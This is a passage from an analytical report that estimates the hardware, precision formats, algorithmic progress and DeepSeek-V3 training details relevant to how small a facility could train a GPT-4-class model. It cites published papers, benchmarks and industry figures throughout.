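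The run also diverged twice. The first divergence, after about 8 trillion tokens, was caused by summing the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32 to save network traffic, and returning to FP32 fixed it. Nvidia never found the cause of the second, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to BF16 did not prevent it, which is evidence against 4-bit arithmetic as the immediate cause. But that BF16 branch started from a model already trained in NVFP4, so earlier damage remains possible. Nvidia returned to a saved copy from about 15 trillion tokens and ended the run sooner than planned.

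Better recipes have not removed the need for some higher-precision layers. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combined the best published techniques, but an 8-billion-parameter model still diverged after 300 billion tokens when every linear layer used NVFP4. The paper also found that weaker recipes often look better early on and that the ranking settles only well after 150 billion tokens, so a developer can't judge a recipe from a short trial. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026), which extends NVFP4 to attention, also leaves the most sensitive attention products in BF16.

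### Peak speed and realised speed

Nvidia's MLPerf runs of Llama 3.1 405B on the GB200 were up to 1.4 times as fast with the 4-bit NVFP4 format as with FP8, although the chip's peak speed is twice as high in FP4. The two results come from successive MLPerf rounds, so other software improvements may account for part of the gain.

Most of the shortfall is simple arithmetic. In Nvidia's measurements, matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the running time for Llama 3 405B. If a share *s* of the time gets *k* times faster, the whole job speeds up by

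**speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)**

With *s* = 0.7 and *k* = 2, the speed-up is 1.54. Leaving 15% of the multiplications in FP8 reduces *s* to about 0.6 and the speed-up to 1.42. This closely matches Nvidia's result, partly by luck, because the value of 0.7 for *s* depends on the software and format in use. Still, the calculation shows that one should expect a speed-up of about 1.4.

Mixture-of-experts models gain less. For DeepSeek-V3, matrix multiplication takes under 50% of the time, so doubling its speed makes the whole job at most 1.33 times as fast. The remaining time goes to sending tokens to their experts, uneven workloads, and the fixed overhead of launching many small operations. GPT-4 was reportedly a mixture-of-experts model too, so this lower figure may be more accurate for the reference run.

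The format also adds work, because the chip has to compute the scaling factors and repack the numbers. For NVFP4, it must also find the largest value in an entire matrix before it can convert any of it. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) measured the effect on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each chip processed 18,800 tokens per second in BF16 and 27,600 with Nvidia's standard NVFP4 software. That is about 1.5 times as fast, although the peak speed in NVFP4 is at least four times that in BF16. Custom code that combined the conversion steps with the multiplications reached 37,900 tokens per second, about twice the BF16 speed.

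There is a tradeoff between speed and accuracy here. One of Hu's custom versions, in MXFP4, processed 37,200 tokens per second and ended with a loss 2.1% higher than with BF16. Nvidia's software, with the last four blocks of the model in BF16, processed 27,100 tokens per second and ended with a loss 0.9% higher.

For the reference run, a 1.4-fold speed-up would reduce the 8-bit estimate from 1,500 GB200s to about 1,100, and the power from 3.1 MW to 2.2 MW. Scaling by peak speed alone would give about 770 chips.

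### What the rounding error costs

| Model | Parameters (active) | Format | Tokens | Loss above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek test models | 16B and 230B | FP8 | 1.33T and 0.9T | under 0.25% (BF16) |
| Nvidia 12B | 12B | NVFP4 | 10T | about 1.5% (FP8) |
| Nemotron-H, newer recipe | 8B | NVFP4 | 1T | under 1.2% (BF16) |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, newer recipe | 30B (3B) | NVFP4 | 1T | under 0.81% (BF16) |
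| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550B (55B) | NVFP4 | 20T | under 0.4% (BF16, short branches) |

Closing a 1% gap in loss can take much more compute, because loss falls slowly as compute increases. In Nvidia's comparison on the 8-billion-parameter model, MXFP4 ended about one percentage point further from BF16 than NVFP4 did, and needed 36% more tokens to catch up. At that rate, closing a 0.4% gap takes about 13% more compute, which cuts a speed-up of 1.4 to about 1.24. Closing a 1.2% gap takes about 45% more, which cancels the speed-up.

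This probably overstates the extra compute needed. The test added tokens to a model of fixed size, which is an inefficient way to lower loss, and benchmark scores moved much less than the loss did. Finishing the run in a more precise format can also close the gap with less extra compute. When Nvidia switched its 12-billion-parameter model to BF16 for the last 18% of training, the loss matched the FP8 run. If FP8 worked equally well for that final stretch, which Nvidia suggests but did not test, the whole run would still be about 1.3 times as fast as one entirely in FP8.

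Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tried to turn such trade-offs into a general law. They trained 465 small language models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits and found that lower precision acts like a smaller model. A model with *N* parameters trained at *P* bits performs like one with

**N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³**

parameters, where γ is a fitted constant. The cube appears because rounding affects the weights, the activations and the attention values separately. To get back to the original performance, the developer has to make the model larger, which uses more compute.

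*Scaling Laws for Precision* puts the most efficient precision at 7–8 bits and predicts that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large. A γ of about 4 roughly reproduces both results. With that value, an 8-bit model needs 1.5 times as many parameters as a 16-bit one. If the compute for each operation is proportional to its bits, the 8-bit run therefore takes 27% less compute, rather than the 50% less it would take with no extra parameters. Going from 8 bits to 4 multiplies the parameters by another 2.6 and increases the compute by 28%.

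DeepSeek's and Nvidia's results are far better than this because Kumar and colleagues fitted their law to models of at most 220 million parameters, mostly with integer formats, and without the refinements in Nvidia's recipe. They presented their numbers as suggestive and expected specialised techniques to close much of the gap. *QuEST* (2025) used a better rounding method and lowered the optimum to around 4 bits. The best precision therefore depends on the recipe and could fall further.

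*Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) notes that nobody has established whether low precision effectively shrinks the model or adds a fixed amount of error. Training a larger model can make up for the shrinkage, but perhaps not for the fixed error.

Kumar and colleagues found that when a model's size is fixed, the best precision rises with the number of tokens per parameter. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) finds that, at low precision, extra data eventually makes a model worse, though larger models and smaller scaling blocks postpone that point. The table loosely fits this pattern. The 12-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 800 tokens per parameter and has the largest gap, while Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained on about 36 and has the smallest gap of the NVFP4 runs. This is weak evidence because the models differ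 in many other ways. But a developer with a small facility who saves compute by training a small model on a great deal of text may gain less from 4-bit arithmetic than Nvidia did with Ultra.

### Counting the gain once

A chip's headline speed already includes the gain from its number format. The GB200's peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic is five times the H100's in 8-bit arithmetic, with a factor of 2.5 from the newer chip and a factor of 2 from the shorter format. An estimate that doubles this fivefold gain for the move to 4-bit counts the format twice.

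The same risk applies to benchmark ratios besides the GB200's 3.2-fold speed-up over Hopper. Nvidia claims that the GB300 trained Llama 3.1 405B 1.9 times as fast as the GB200, with 512 chips each, but the GB200 result comes from the earlier FP8 round. Dividing 1.9 by 1.4 leaves a gain of roughly 1.4 for the GB300 itself.

Utilisation and the peak speed it is multiplied by have to refer to the same number format. If 4-bit arithmetic doubles the peak but makes training only 1.4 times as fast, a utilisation of 33% falls to 23%. Hu's MXFP4 version ran at 86% of the chip's BF16 peak, which is at most 22% of its 4-bit peak. Multiplying the 4-bit peak by 86% would overstate the speed at least fourfold.

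Using a measured speed avoids this problem. Nvidia's Megatron Core software trained DeepSeek-V3 at 1.05×10^15 FLOP/s per GB200, which is 42% of the 16-bit peak or 21% of the 8-bit peak. At that speed, the reference run needs about 2,450 GB200s and 4.9 MW, close to the 2,500 chips estimated from the MLPerf results.

Training compute does not depend on the number format, because a 4-bit multiplication and a 16-bit one each count as one FLOP. The gain from shorter numbers therefore multiplies with the gain from methods that reduce FLOP, though any extra tokens or parameters needed to make up for rounding reduce the combined gain.

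## How fast does the compute needed for a fixed capability fall?

Faster chips and shorter number formats let a smaller facility perform the same number of FLOP. Better methods and data reduce the number of FLOP needed, and researchers state this reduction as a yearly factor. At a rate of three times a year, for example, the same capability needs a third of the compute after one year. This is usually called algorithmic progress, which is a little misleading because much of the reduction comes from better data.

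Unlike the first developer to reach a capability, a follower knows the goal is reachable, can often read how others reached it, and can train on text that the leading models produce. The fall in the compute that followers need is catch-up progress, and it helps determine how small a facility can train a GPT-4-class model. People forecasting the best future models need to measure the performance effect instead.

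Published estimates of how much the compute falls each year range from about 1.6-fold to about 60-fold. Over three years, the low estimate implies a reduction of roughly fourfold and the high one roughly 200,000-fold.

### Two ways to measure the rate

The more direct method is to pick a score on a benchmark or index, list the models that reached it, and keep each one that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list. The slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of their compute against release date gives the yearly fall.

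Take three invented models with the same score. One needed 2×10^25 FLOP, another, released a year later, needed 4×10^24, and the last, a year after that, needed 2×10^23. The base-10 logarithms are 25.3, 24.6 and 23.3. For three evenly spaced points, the slope of the best-fitting line is half the difference between the last value and the first:

**slope = (23.3 − 25.3) / 2 = −1.0**

A slope of −1 means that the compute falls tenfold each year. If the compute figure for the last model is too low by a factor of 2.2, the average error when Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, the slope becomes −0.83 and the compute falls 6.7-fold each year.

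Estimates are distorted more when the models compared were released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that carelessly extrapolating from that pair would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, per year.

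Their main method is a statistical model. It first puts 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, assuming that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 one of 2.65. The next step relates capability *C* to training compute *F*:

**C = k × ln(F) + b**

Here *k* is how much capability a developer gains by spending more compute on the same recipe, and *b* is the quality of the recipe, meaning both algorithms and data. When *b* rises by Δb over a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of

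**exp(Δb / k)**

Ho and colleagues isolated *k* using three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

The result depends heavily on *k*. Llama 2's value of 0.20 gives a fourfold fall per year, while Llama 3.1's value of 0.12 gives a twentyfold fall, and the paper finds no explanation for the difference. When *k* is small, extra compute adds little capability, so the formula attributes most of the observed improvement to better recipes. Estimating *k* from every model with a known compute figure gives 0.22 and a fall of 2.7 times per year. That rate is probably too low, because later models have both more compute and better recipes,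 so the fit attributes some of the recipes' effect to compute.

### The estimates

The best-known estimate, that the compute needed falls threefold each year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who studied how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that this compounds to a reduction of about 22,000 times over the period. The estimate covers only pre-training and stops before reasoning models appeared, so it is now a historical figure. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, reports in a 2026 review for Epoch AI that with updated data the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year. The review also lists a threefold annual estimate from a statistical model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025).

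Another estimate in the review, by Aaron Scher in December 2025, uses models released between 2023 and 2025. Scher took compute figures from Epoch AI's database and measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Scher then fitted a separate line at each five-point step on the index. The median slope was a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels Scher considered most informative was nearly 60-fold. After allowing for the method's weaknesses and for other research, Scher forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

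GPT-4 scored 21.5 on that index. The line for a score of 20 starts with GPT-4 in March 2023 and ends in July 2025, falling by a factor of 8.6 a year, or about 150 in all. As a check on their main method, Ho and colleagues also fitted lines for bands of capability instead of index scores. The band from 1.4 to 1.7, which contains GPT-4, gives a tenfold fall each year. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 overlaps it by two thirds but gives a 300-fold fall each year.

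Scher also compared two Alibaba models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6×10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, scored higher with 11 times less compute, equivalent to a 47-fold fall per year. The two were about equally capable before post-training, so the saving in pre-training looks real. The newer model scored higher because it reasoned at length, using about seven times as many tokens to complete the index's tests.

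Ho's own best guess, after weighing the published estimates and counting post-training, is about ten times a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Times less compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | mostly pre-training | 3 | 2–40 |
| Ho and colleagues, statistical model | mostly pre-training | 6 | 1–50 |
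| Ho and colleagues, regression on compute and date | mostly pre-training | 20 | 7–40 |
| Ho and colleagues, line fits | mostly pre-training | 10 (median) | 2–400 |
| Scher, line fits | mostly pre-training, 2023–2025 | 16 (median), 57 (weighted) | 2–30,000 |
| Scher, forecast | the year from late 2025 | 20 | 2–200 |
| Ho, best guess | all training compute | 10 | 2–50 |

The ranges for the line fits show the spread of the individual lines, those in the last two rows are personal 80% intervals, and the others are statistical confidence intervals.

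### Architecture and data

Ho finds a tenfold annual fall in compute hard to reconcile with how little the models have changed. At that rate, the compute needed would have fallen about a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Yet both are Transformers, the type of neural network used in nearly all language models since 2018.

Gundlach and colleagues trained small Transformers and swapped out one improvement at a time, such as the method for encoding word order or the rule for adjusting parameters, to measure how much compute each saved. Most saved less than a factor of two. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reaches a similar view from the literature, estimating that all changes to the core learning method since 2018 have together saved less than a factor of ten, or about 30% a year.

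Better data seems to have reduced the compute needed more than better model recipes did, at least for small models. Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose a published model recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better recipes cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 3.7, and better data cut it by a factor of 12. The 2019 collection was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers could use text that a trained classifier had picked from scrapes of the whole web as most likely to improve a model.

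Combined improvements tend to save less compute than the product of their separate savings. Patel and Han found that upgrading recipe and data together cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. Multiplying the separate savings of 3.7 and 12 would give 44. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, all the changes together cut compute by a factor of 7.9, while the product of the separate savings was 21.7. Estimates that multiply gains from different papers will therefore tend to be too high.

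Patel and Han's rate is about half the historical rate of three times a year. They suggest many gains appear only in larger models, and did not test better tokenizers, synthetic data or text written by paid experts. The benchmark also affects the result, and they expect different data would help on coding or problem-solving tests. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge agrees that data has produced most of the progress but sees algorithms starting to contribute more, through DeepSeek's more efficient form of attention, a new optimiser called Muon, and reinforcement learning.

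The nanochat project, a small replication of GPT-2, gives a rough check. It matches the original on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, software that keeps the chips busier for 2.5, better learning methods for 5 and better data for 8. Only the better methods and data reduce the FLOP needed, by a factor of 40 in total, or 1.7 per year. Chip prices and utilisation already account for the other two factors, so including them in algorithmic progress would count them twice.

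### Distillation

Training on a stronger model's outputs can save far more compute than filtering web text. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, the model it learned from, and needed 3% of the compute used to train that teacher. The 3% excludes the teacher's own training, which is correct for estimating the size of a follower's facility if the teacher already exists and the follower can query or download it.

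Ho and colleagues' main estimate is that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of six each year. They tried to exclude distilled models from this estimate, and including them lowered the factor to five. This suggests that distillation is not the main cause of the measured fall, but the test is weak because developers often don't say whether they used distillation. OpenAI's o3, for example, may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

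The US government treats distillation as central to how Chinese companies catch up. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, in breach of the providers' terms. They said DeepSeek used such tokens to train V3 and its reasoning model R1, and that distillation significantly shortens development and reduces the cost of training a frontier model.

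Billions of tokens is far fewer than the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3. If the advisory is right, the saving probably came in post-training, where a modest number of good examples can greatly change a model's behaviour.

The Chinese embassy had already called the same charge "pure slander" in April, when the White House made it in a memo, according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time as companies get better at detecting and blocking distillation, Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Blocking would slow a developer who needs the newest models, but it would do much less to stop someone aiming at GPT-4's level, who can learn from models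 whose parameters are public.

DeepSeek's report on its V4 model, which Lawfare quotes, puts V4 about three to six months behind the best models. A lag this short could reflect heavy distillation, but it could also reflect good methods spreading quickly. Ho's review mentions researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that distillation does not explain all of the catching up.

### Post-training

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 show how much the later stages of training can add. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, many people found it disappointing and took it as a sign that larger pre-training runs no longer brought worthwhile gains, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released that August, used a smaller final training run. Yet it scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, against 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a gap equal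 to about a year of progress by the best models.

With *k* at 0.168, GPT-4.5's recipe would have needed about 28 times more compute to close that gap. OpenAI closed it mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the developer strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series are all built on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement therefore came from post-training alone.

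The factor of 28 overstates the general saving in compute. Ho and colleagues' benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, where reinforcement learning helps most. Reasoning models also write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so part of the compute moves from training to use. Ho and Berg (2025), cited in Ho's review, estimate that the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to about ten times the pre-training compute on two tests, one of graduate-level science and one of competition mathematics.

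A follower gets that tenfold gain only once, but lines fitted to data from 2023 to 2025 spread it over two or three years as if it were a steady trend. This alone could raise the measured rate by a factor of two or three. More reinforcement learning may bring further gains, but their size depends on how much compute developers use for it, and few publish that figure. Scher believes post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training in the vast majority of the models in the fits, with exceptions such as Grok 4.

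### Gains that grow with scale

The compute needed for a fixed capability fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues account for less than a 10-fold saving. Adding generous estimates for better data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs still leaves the total below 100-fold. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to two changes that save more compute in larger training runs.

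The replacement of the LSTM, an older type of network, by the Transformer in 2017 reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss. Researchers trained both types at sizes up to 29 million parameters and tracked the loss as compute grew. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The gap between a model's loss and the lowest loss any model can reach shrank as compute to the power −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. The compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer therefore grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 1.39 (0.093/0.067). On these figures, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

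The other change was in how developers divided compute between model size and training text. Until 2022 the standard advice, named after the researcher Jared Kaplan, was to put most of any extra compute into a bigger model. DeepMind's Chinchilla study then showed that developers should increase model size and the amount of text in equal proportion. The old advice wasted little compute in small runs but more and more as runs grew.

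Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 on the trend they use. At that scale, the Transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6, for a total factor of about 3,360. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, the two changes whose savings depend on scale, account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

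That total is extrapolated from runs about five orders of magnitude smaller than those it applies to. If the difference between the two exponents is off by up to 25% in either direction, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves constrained to fit the measured results. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is much more certain than the size of the extrapolated gain, because it rests on direct measurements.

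For a developer whose compute budget never grew, progress would have been much slower. At 10^16 FLOP, the decade's algorithmic gain might be only 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has benefited companies with large budgets more.

Someone rebuilding GPT-4, however, would gain nothing further from either change, because both predate its release and OpenAI had probably already used them. They contributed a large part of the three-times-a-year rate for 2012 to 2023, so that rate can't simply be carried forward from GPT-4. The paper makes the same point with mixture-of-experts Transformers, whose advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year as budgets rise, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two.

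Even a small facility of a hundred H100s, running for 90 days at one-third utilisation, performs about 2.5×10^23 FLOP, some twenty times the paper's typical 2023 run. Any cluster that could plausibly train a GPT-4-class model works at a scale where the Transformer's advantage is large. Some gains are larger at small scale, though. Patel and Han suspect that careful data filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste, while large ones can absorb mediocre text.

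If newer methods also work better at scale, the compute needed for older capabilities should fall more slowly than the compute needed for recent ones. Scher's trend lines loosely fit this. The compute needed falls by a factor of 9 to 11 a year at index scores of 15 and 20, and by a factor of at least 16 a year at every level from 25 to 45. But the higher levels also cover a shorter and later period, when reasoning models were arriving. Ho gives a reason not to rely on scale alone. Models improved greatly in the year before the review without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that more easily.

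### Tuned benchmarks, unknown compute and unequal labs

Ho and colleagues tested how much training towards known benchmarks inflates the scores of new models. They compared scores on benchmarks for which large developers had published results with scores on the other benchmarks. Models scored only 0.12 capability units higher on the published set, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced a gap as large. With *k* at 0.168, 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of two in compute. Tuning to benchmarks could therefore explain a one-off twofold saving, but not tenfold savings every year for several years.

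The test would miss a broader problem, that nearly all benchmarks are short exams. Scher's line for a score of 25 depends heavily on EXAONE 4.0, a 1.2-billion-parameter model that the Korean company LG released in July 2025. The line for GPT-4's level ends on the same date. EXAONE 4.0 has less than a thousandth of GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion parameters, so it cannot store nearly as wide a range of facts, whatever its score.

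Errors in the compute figures also bias line fits towards fast rates. The method keeps only the model that used the least compute at each level, so an underestimate sets the line, while an overestimate usually has no effect. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a fall of about 200-fold a year because the database had wrong compute figures for a couple of models. Missing figures can have the same effect. The line for Grok 3's level starts with Grok 3 because nobody has a good estimate for OpenAI's o1, which reached that level earlier and may have used less compute. Starting from an inefficient model makes the later fall look steeper.

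One critic argued that Scher's result came mostly from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which many people consider wasteful. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. The critic withdrew that objection but still considered the method too sensitive to arbitrary choices.

Scher and the critic then made nearly the same prediction. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8×10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later a model would score 65 with as little as 1.9×10^23 FLOP, about 20 times less. The critic predicted 3×10^23 FLOP, about 13 times less, and added that benchmark tuning would make the compute needed for a given score appear to fall faster than the compute needed for the same real capability. The predictions can be scored only if the index keeps the same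 mix of tests, and Scher expected that mix to change.

Parker Whitfill objects that the statistical models assume all labs have equally good recipes at any given date, which is clearly false. If the labs with the best recipes also spend the most, the fit cannot separate the contributions of compute and skill to their lead. Correcting for this could make the growth in the 2024 estimate up to nine times slower, and Ho calls the criticism potentially devastating. The correction could also make the growth faster.

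Comparing models from the same lab removes part of the problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho's review derives from that gap that the compute needed falls by a factor of two to five a year. Scher's comparison of two Alibaba models gave a factor of 47 a year, but it covers less than eight months and the newer model uses reasoning.

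The most defensible estimate seems to be that the compute needed to train a GPT-4-class model has fallen by a factor of three to ten a year since 2023. The lower end is close to the OpenAI comparison, and the upper end is close to the two line fits for GPT-4's own level, which gave nine and ten. The lower end is safer for capabilities that depend on broad knowledge, which very small models cannot hold, while the upper end is more suitable for mathematics and coding, where reinforcement learning and distillation help most. None of the line fits includes a model released after September 2025, so any figure for a later period is an extrapolation.

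## What did DeepSeek-V3 show about training on two thousand chips?

GPT-4's training figures come from outsiders, but DeepSeek published its own for DeepSeek-V3, which scores higher than GPT-4. DeepSeek, which the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in May 2023, released the model in December 2024 with its parameters, a description of the method and a count of the chip-hours. The next month, investors around the world sold technology shares because they feared that cheap models threatened leaders such as Nvidia, according to CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*.

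### The run and its scores

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 H800 chips, in 256 servers of eight. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training, for a total of 2.788 million. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million, which headlines rounded to $6 million.

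| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 88.5 | 87.2 | 88.3 | 88.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 | 51.1 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 90.2 | 74.6 | 78.3 | 73.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 | 24.5 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 | 17.1 |

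GPT-4o was OpenAI's successor to GPT-4, so V3 is comfortably GPT-4-class, though it is weak at recalling obscure facts. DeepSeek ran these tests itself and left out OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that was already stronger than V3 at mathematics and science.

### From chip-hours to FLOP and megawatts

At six FLOP per active parameter per token, the compute for pre-training was

**6 × 37×10^9 × 14.8×10^12 ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP**

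or about a sixth of the reference run. The rule of six leaves out part of the attention step. DeepSeek's engineers put the full count at about 250 billion FLOP per token (Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*), which raises the total to 3.7×10^24.

Dividing 2.664 million chip-hours by 2,048 chips gives 1,300 hours, or 54 days. The later stages add two and a half days, for about 57 in all. The average speed of each chip during pre-training was therefore

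**3.3×10^24 / (2.664×10^6 × 3,600) ≈ 3.4×10^14 FLOP/s**

That is 17% of the H800's 8-bit peak. With the fuller count of FLOP, the speed is 3.9×10^14 FLOP/s, or just under 20%. Zhao and colleagues measured almost exactly this speed on the cluster but report it as 39%, because they divide by the 16-bit peak. They also give a figure of 44% for the same work, which counts operations on the whole attention matrix, including the half that the model doesn't use.

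The chip-hour count may be slightly too low. DeepSeek reports 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying that by the run's 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2.664 million. The company may therefore have calculated the total from the cluster's steady speed, which would leave out time lost to failures. Those losses were probably modest, since the run had no rollbacks. A small cluster helps limit them, because the chance of a breakdown on a given day rises in proportion to the number of machines.

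V3's speed suggests that the estimate of 3,900 H100s for the reference run in 8-bit arithmetic may be too low. That estimate assumed one third of the 8-bit peak. At V3's 3.9×10^14 FLOP/s per chip, the run would need about 6,700 H800s and 11 MW, which is closer to the 16-bit estimate of 7,800 chips.

DeepSeek published no power figure. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kW, so 256 similar servers would draw at most about 2.6 MW. EPRI's figure of 1,500 watts per chip, which includes networking, gives an IT load of 3.1 MW, and cooling brings the site to 3.4 MW. Such a cluster would fill about 64 racks and need a building of roughly 700 square metres.

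### Training with slow links

To comply with US export rules, Nvidia cut the speed of NVLink, which connects the eight chips in a server, from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second on the H800. That is 200 in each direction, of which DeepSeek could use about 160. Each chip also had an InfiniBand network link to other servers, with a top speed of 50 gigabytes per second.

The largest saving came from the model's design and had little to do with the links. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, each token passes through 8 experts selected from 256, plus one expert that every token uses. According to Zhao and colleagues, training V3 takes 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 394 billion for Alibaba's Qwen 72B and 2,448 billion for Llama 405B, which both use all their parameters for every token.

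But sparse activation creates traffic, because tokens have to travel to whichever chips hold their experts. Without steps to reduce this traffic, V3's chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing. DeepSeek addressed the problem partly in how it divided the model. In training, it avoided the usual split of each layer across the eight chips in a server, which depends on fast NVLink connections. Instead, it cut the model into 16 successive stages and spread the experts of each stage over 64 chips in eight servers.

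DeepSeek then used its DualPipe software to overlap the remaining traffic with computation. DualPipe feeds batches of text into the stages from both ends at once, so a chip can compute on one batch while another batch's data is in transit. This requires memory for a second copy of the parameters. About 2 seconds of waiting remained in each 20-second training step, mostly because stages at the ends of the chain run out of work.

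DeepSeek also changed the model to suit the network. A token's eight experts could sit on eight different servers, so the software limits each token to experts on at most four. The token crosses the slow InfiniBand link once per server, and the faster NVLink passes it to the right chips inside. This halves the worst-case traffic between servers.

This forwarding took up as many as 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, or 15% of its arithmetic capacity. That is one reason V3 ran so far below the 8-bit peak. Another is that DeepSeek kept attention and some other operations in 16-bit arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues want future chips to have separate circuits for forwarding.

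DeepSeek-V3's multi-head latent attention probably helped the training cluster less than its reputation suggests. A model generating text keeps a record of every earlier token, and latent attention compresses that record to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 405B. The saving applies mainly to running the model. It matters for reinforcement learning, where the model generates enormous numbers of practice answers, but much less for pre-training, where the model only processes existing text.

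This design does not require exactly 2,048 chips. Zhao and colleagues write that the network could have grown to 16,384, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over two thousand. The number therefore reflects what DeepSeek could deploy. It is not the minimum for such a model, and it may not be the size the company would have chosen. A small cluster has a cheaper network. Zhao and colleagues estimate about $4,400 per connection for a network with two layers of switches and $7,500 for a conventional one with three, which very large clusters need.

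DeepSeek has since released the code for DualPipe and for communication between experts. A developer who repeats the run with ordinary H100s or newer chips would have faster links and could skip part of the engineering work.

### What the chip-hours leave out

DeepSeek states that its figure excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The technical report describes enough of those tests to estimate part of the excluded compute. DeepSeek tested 8-bit arithmetic, an objective that makes the model predict two tokens ahead instead of one, and a new way of spreading tokens evenly among experts. For each technique, it trained a small and a large model with the technique and without it. The small models had 2.4 billion active parameters and the large ones about 21 billion, and each saw between 0.5 and 1.3 trillion tokens. If DeepSeek trained all twelve models separately,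 they took about 6×10^23 FLOP, or 19% of the compute used in the final run.

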